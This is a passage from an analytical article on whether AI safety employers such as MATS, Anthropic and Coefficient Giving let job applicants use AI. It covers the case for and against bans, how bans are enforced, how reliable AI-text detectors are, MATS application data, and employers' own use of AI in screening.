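| MATS | No AI writing | No AI writing unless the test permits it | — |
| UK AI Security Institute and Civil Service | AI may help, but the content must be true and the applicant's own | No AI in personality or ability tests | No AI |
| Coefficient Giving | No AI on the general form | — | — |

METR and Apollo Research describe their hiring stages online but don't say whether candidates may use AI. Apollo wants people who use AI tools and coding agents fluently every day, and its take-home test resembles real work at the company. Candidates could reasonably disagree about whether Apollo allows AI in the test. Both employers may explain their rules when they send it out.

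None of these rules mentions work trials. Candidates in a trial would presumably use the same tools as staff, since the purpose is to see them do the job. The employer still has to tell them which AI services they may use with its code and data.

### Own thinking or assisted output?

Anthropic originally explained the case for a ban well. An employer wants to learn about the candidate, and text written by an AI model is mostly evidence about the model. Coefficient Giving similarly believes that unassisted answers give it the clearest sense of a person's voice, thinking and fit.

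The argument for allowing AI is that tests should reflect the job. Google DeepMind's team mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong coding agents, so it lets candidates use them. A test without AI could reject an engineer who directs agents very well but is out of practice at writing code by hand, or favour one who writes excellent code but trusts everything an agent produces.

Both sides want to predict performance in a job that involves AI, and either rule can make the prediction worse. Allowing AI can make candidates' scores too similar. Suppose that, without AI, differences in skill produce a standard deviation of 10 points in scores, and luck produces a standard deviation of 5. The test's reliability, the share of the variance that comes from skill, is 100/125 = 0.8. If AI helps weak candidates more than strong ones, the standard deviation from skill might shrink to 3 points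 while the standard deviation from luck stays at 5. Reliability then falls to 9/34, or about 0.26. If the test still measures the same skill, its correlation with job performance would fall from 0.33 to about 0.19.

Banning AI can make a test predict performance just as poorly, because the test then measures the wrong skill. Suppose a test taken with AI would correlate at 0.33 with performance, and people's skill without AI correlates at only 0.6 with their skill with it. If unaided skill predicts performance only through its correlation with aided skill, an equally reliable test without AI would correlate with performance at about 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.20.

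These numbers are invented, and no alignment employer seems to have published the real ones. Still, they suggest that an employer that allows AI should make the task hard enough that an agent needs direction partway through, so that the scores spread out again. Google DeepMind's warning to candidates who decline to use agents suggests its interviews contain more work than most people could finish by hand in the time allowed.

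### Motivation, proposals and code

The case for banning AI is strongest for statements of motivation. Researchers rarely have to explain at work why they wanted the job, so allowing AI here wouldn't make the application more like the work. An AI model can also write a plausible reason for joining any safety team, so the employer would learn more from two clumsy sentences the applicant wrote alone.

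Applicants who think clearly but write awkward English can use AI to fix their grammar without changing the reasons they give. Anthropic's rule permits this, but MATS's seems not to, at least if the model rewrites any sentences. Google DeepMind accepts bullet points and asks for blunt language, so applicants have less need for such help and gain little from a polished style. That seems better than enforcing rules about grammar tools.

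Research proposals are a harder case, because the researchers who write them at work increasingly use AI. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes tools that staff at Coefficient Giving have built. One turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, which a grant investigator must then review. A biosecurity researcher who works with teams of AI agents reports being 5 to 10 times faster. But Webster found AI "still quite poor at writing serviceable prose" in May 2026, and gave up trying to write the article with it.

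In one of Coefficient Giving's example tests, research applicants build a cost-effectiveness model from a set of documents. Staff can now get a first draft of a similar estimate from AI, so banning AI would test applicants on a step that staff may skip. The employer could instead ask candidates to correct a flawed AI-generated estimate. If the test is to write a research proposal, candidates could choose a question and defend it in half a page without AI, then use any tools to develop the plan. The first part would show their own judgement, and the second would show how well they use the tools.

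Phil Zealley, who leads recruiting at Coefficient Giving, wrote in February 2026 that language models have made writing skill harder to assess. In response, the organization is designing tests of judgement in complex situations, which it thinks models can't easily replicate, and trying formats that include video. Video may help less than it seems to, since a candidate can read out an AI-written script.

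The case for allowing AI is strongest in coding, because engineers at these organizations use agents constantly. An employer might still want to know whether a candidate can read and write simple code, since someone who can't will struggle to notice an agent's mistakes. The software company Sonar has a rule that would suit a safety team. According to its *Our Philosophy*, engineering candidates may generally use AI to code, but one interview may include a very simple problem they must solve without it.

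### Can employers enforce a ban?

If an employer bans AI but doesn't enforce the ban, candidates who break it gain an advantage. Suppose 100 candidates take a test and the 20 highest scorers get interviews. If 20 candidates secretly use an AI system that outscores the other 80, nobody who followed the rule gets an interview. The employer would have done better to allow AI for everyone, even if the scores would then be a poor measure of skill.

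Supervising tests is the most direct way to enforce a ban on AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* warns that a ban will be hard or impossible to enforce in remote interviews. ZipRecruiter found in its October survey that many employers outside the field have moved their skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. Coefficient Giving may hold part or all of a late work test in person. In-person testing is practical for five finalists but not for 500 applicants across several continents, so candidates could still use AI undetected in the early stages.

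A quicker check is to question candidates about their answers, as interviewers already do about past projects. Twenty minutes with each of 50 candidates would take about 17 hours. A candidate who used AI but understood the result would pass, which is a good outcome for many research jobs. But the conversation can't prove who wrote the text. Nervous people sometimes explain their own work badly, so a poor conversation should lower the score but not count as proof of cheating.

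Bans on AI in live assessments also need exceptions, because some candidates with disabilities may rely on software that uses it. Anthropic asks anyone who needs an accommodation to tell the recruiter early.

### How reliable are AI-text detectors?

A detector is a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote a piece of text. It produces a false positive when it labels human writing as AI-generated, and a false negative when it fails to flag AI writing.

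*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) compared three leading commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with a free one based on the RoBERTa model. The free detector wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human text as AI-written, depending on the conditions. The commercial detectors did far better, with Pangram ahead of the other two. An employer weighing a claim about detectors' accuracy should therefore check which detector it refers to. The employer should also check how recent the evidence is, because the University of Kentucky notes that detectors' effectiveness changes as companies release new AI tools.

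The fewer applicants who use AI against the rules, the weaker the evidence a detector's flag provides, so even a good detector's flags can often be wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have AI write their answers, and the detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 270 people correctly and 7 wrongly, so under 3% of the flagged applicants are innocent. Now suppose a clear rule reduces the number using AI to 20. The detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged applicants are innocent.

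Detection errors may also affect some groups more than others. OwnYourAI's *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* summarizes research that tested 16 detection systems on English student essays. The biases were generally inconsistent across systems, but several systems were more likely to label English learners' essays as machine-generated. Many applicants to safety organizations also write in a second language, though the research covered student essays, not job applications.

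Replacing the software with human readers wouldn't solve this. The people who judged the same essays showed no significant bias, but they were poor at the task. Around 74% of the hiring managers in the survey Burleigh cites believed they could spot AI-written applications.

AI detectors are more useful for enforcing some rules than others. MATS prohibits any AI-written passage, so a correct flag is enough to establish a violation. Anthropic lets candidates polish their own drafts with Claude, and a detector may not be able to distinguish a polished draft from an answer that Claude invented. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to ask candidates about the experience behind the answer.

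### AI misuse in the MATS research-taste test

The anonymous analysis of MATS applications contains rare data on candidates who broke a rule. Of the 393 applicants for experimental research who took the research-taste test for summer 2026, MATS labelled 24 as having cheated with AI. MATS recorded their results alongside those of the other takers:

| Group | People | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
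|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Nearly met expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Fell below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The flagged applicants scored almost exactly as well as the top group, so AI apparently helped them match the best 14% of test-takers on a written measure of research taste. Some of them may have been strong candidates anyway. Markers may also have looked more closely at suspiciously good answers, in which case people who cheated and scored badly would be missing from the flagged group.

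Mentors ranked only 3 of the 24 flagged applicants. With so few people, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%, which is still well below the top group's 47%. The analysis concludes that mentors discounted the scores when they had evidence of misuse. This is likely, though the flagged applicants could also have been weaker in other ways.

Undetected cheating is the greater worry. If MATS caught only half of the people who misused AI, another 24 remained among the unflagged takers. If they scored about as high as the people who were caught, many of them would be in the top group of 55, where mentors had no reason to doubt them. The test would then appear to predict research performance less well than it does, because some of the highest scores would belong to people whose research taste it hadn't measured.

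### Did MATS penalize AI-written applications?

MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, an AI-text detector. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* covers 2,104 people, of whom 772 (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated. The share varied a lot by type of text. Where a track had two questions, the table gives the range.

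| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Writing samples | 7–12% |
| Reasoning about theory of change (how work leads to its intended effect) | 22% |
| Questions for experimental research | 33–38% |
| Questions for policy and strategy | 42–44% |
| Questions for technical governance | 51% |

False positives probably explain little of this. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, someone who wrote four answers would have about a 4% chance of at least one false flag. Pangram also flagged only a small share of writing samples, and it should have flagged more if it often mistook human prose for AI. But a flag doesn't show how someone used AI. According to the analysis, Pangram can flag people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing.

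Mentors were less likely to rank applicants whose theory-of-change answer Pangram flagged. They ranked 5.1% of these 430 applicants, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answer Pangram rated as fully human. A gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The overview of the MATS analysis calls this an implicit penalty and recommends a more explicit policy.

The data don't show that anyone penalized AI use. People who let AI write their answers may have less experience or less interest in the programme, and their answers may be worse. Flagged answers were also more common in the governance tracks, where applicants may have had different chances of being ranked. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors, AI detection had almost no relation to the composite score (correlation -0.03), but those whom mentors ranked had slightly less AI-detected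 text than the others (AUC 0.55). Mentors may have disliked the style, or noticed weaknesses that the composite score didn't reflect.

MATS could test whether reviewers penalize AI use by giving them a mix of answers flagged and not flagged by an AI detector, and showing the detector's results to a random half of the reviewers. If only the reviewers who see the results give flagged answers lower marks, they are penalizing AI use. If all the reviewers do, the answers are worse or the reviewers recognize the style.

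A hidden penalty hurts applicants who guess the rule wrongly. Someone who had just applied to Anthropic, for example, might have polished a MATS answer with Claude in good faith. Under MATS's current rule, applicants no longer have to guess, but someone wrongly judged to have used AI could now be disqualified, where before they would have had only a slightly lower chance of a place.

### When AI grades the applicants

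Employers also use AI in hiring. In the summer 2026 round, AI models screened and scored MATS applications before any mentor saw them. Apollo Research's *Expression of Interest* says that AI tools help screen CVs and match candidates to jobs, while the recruitment team makes the final decisions. Coefficient Giving's advertisement *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which closed in August 2026, says that the organization may use AI in the initial screening, including to detect AI-drafted applications. Anthropic uses Claude to write interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to approach, but doesn't let it make hiring decisions.

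An employer can use AI for marking and still forbid applicants to write with it, because the employer isn't taking the test. It owes applicants accurate marking and fair notice of the rules. An AI marker might prefer AI-written prose, though the MATS data show no sign of this. Applicants with more AI-detected text got slightly lower composite scores (a correlation of -0.09).

When an organization promises that humans make the decisions, a recruiter might read every application in full, read only the AI's summary, or approve a list of rejections without opening any of the applications. Coefficient Giving wrote in February that it manually reviews every application to avoid missing people whose CVs lack a certain keyword. That is compatible with its later notice about AI screening, but applicants can't tell whether the reviewer sees the AI's assessment first. At MATS, more than half of the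 applicants for experimental research never reached a mentor, largely because of AI-generated scores. Its public description of the winter 2027 process doesn't mention AI grading, and it may have changed its methods since the summer.

Employers could reasonably keep their scoring guides secret, since applicants would write to match them. They have much less reason to hide that an AI model does the scoring, or whether a person reads the applications it scores low. Rules on applicants' use of AI should cover translation and grammar tools as well as chatbots, and explain what happens after an AI detector flags someone.

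A flagged applicant should get a chance to respond, perhaps by showing the document's editing history or discussing the answer in a short call. Ten-minute calls with all 772 people Pangram flagged would take almost 130 hours. Calling only those who would otherwise advance would take MATS far less time, and no one would lose a place because of an unchecked flag.

Employers should also check the AI's rejections. Reading a random 100 of them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. If reviewers would have kept 10 of those 100, and the AI rejected 900 people in total, about 90 of the 900 probably deserved a closer look.
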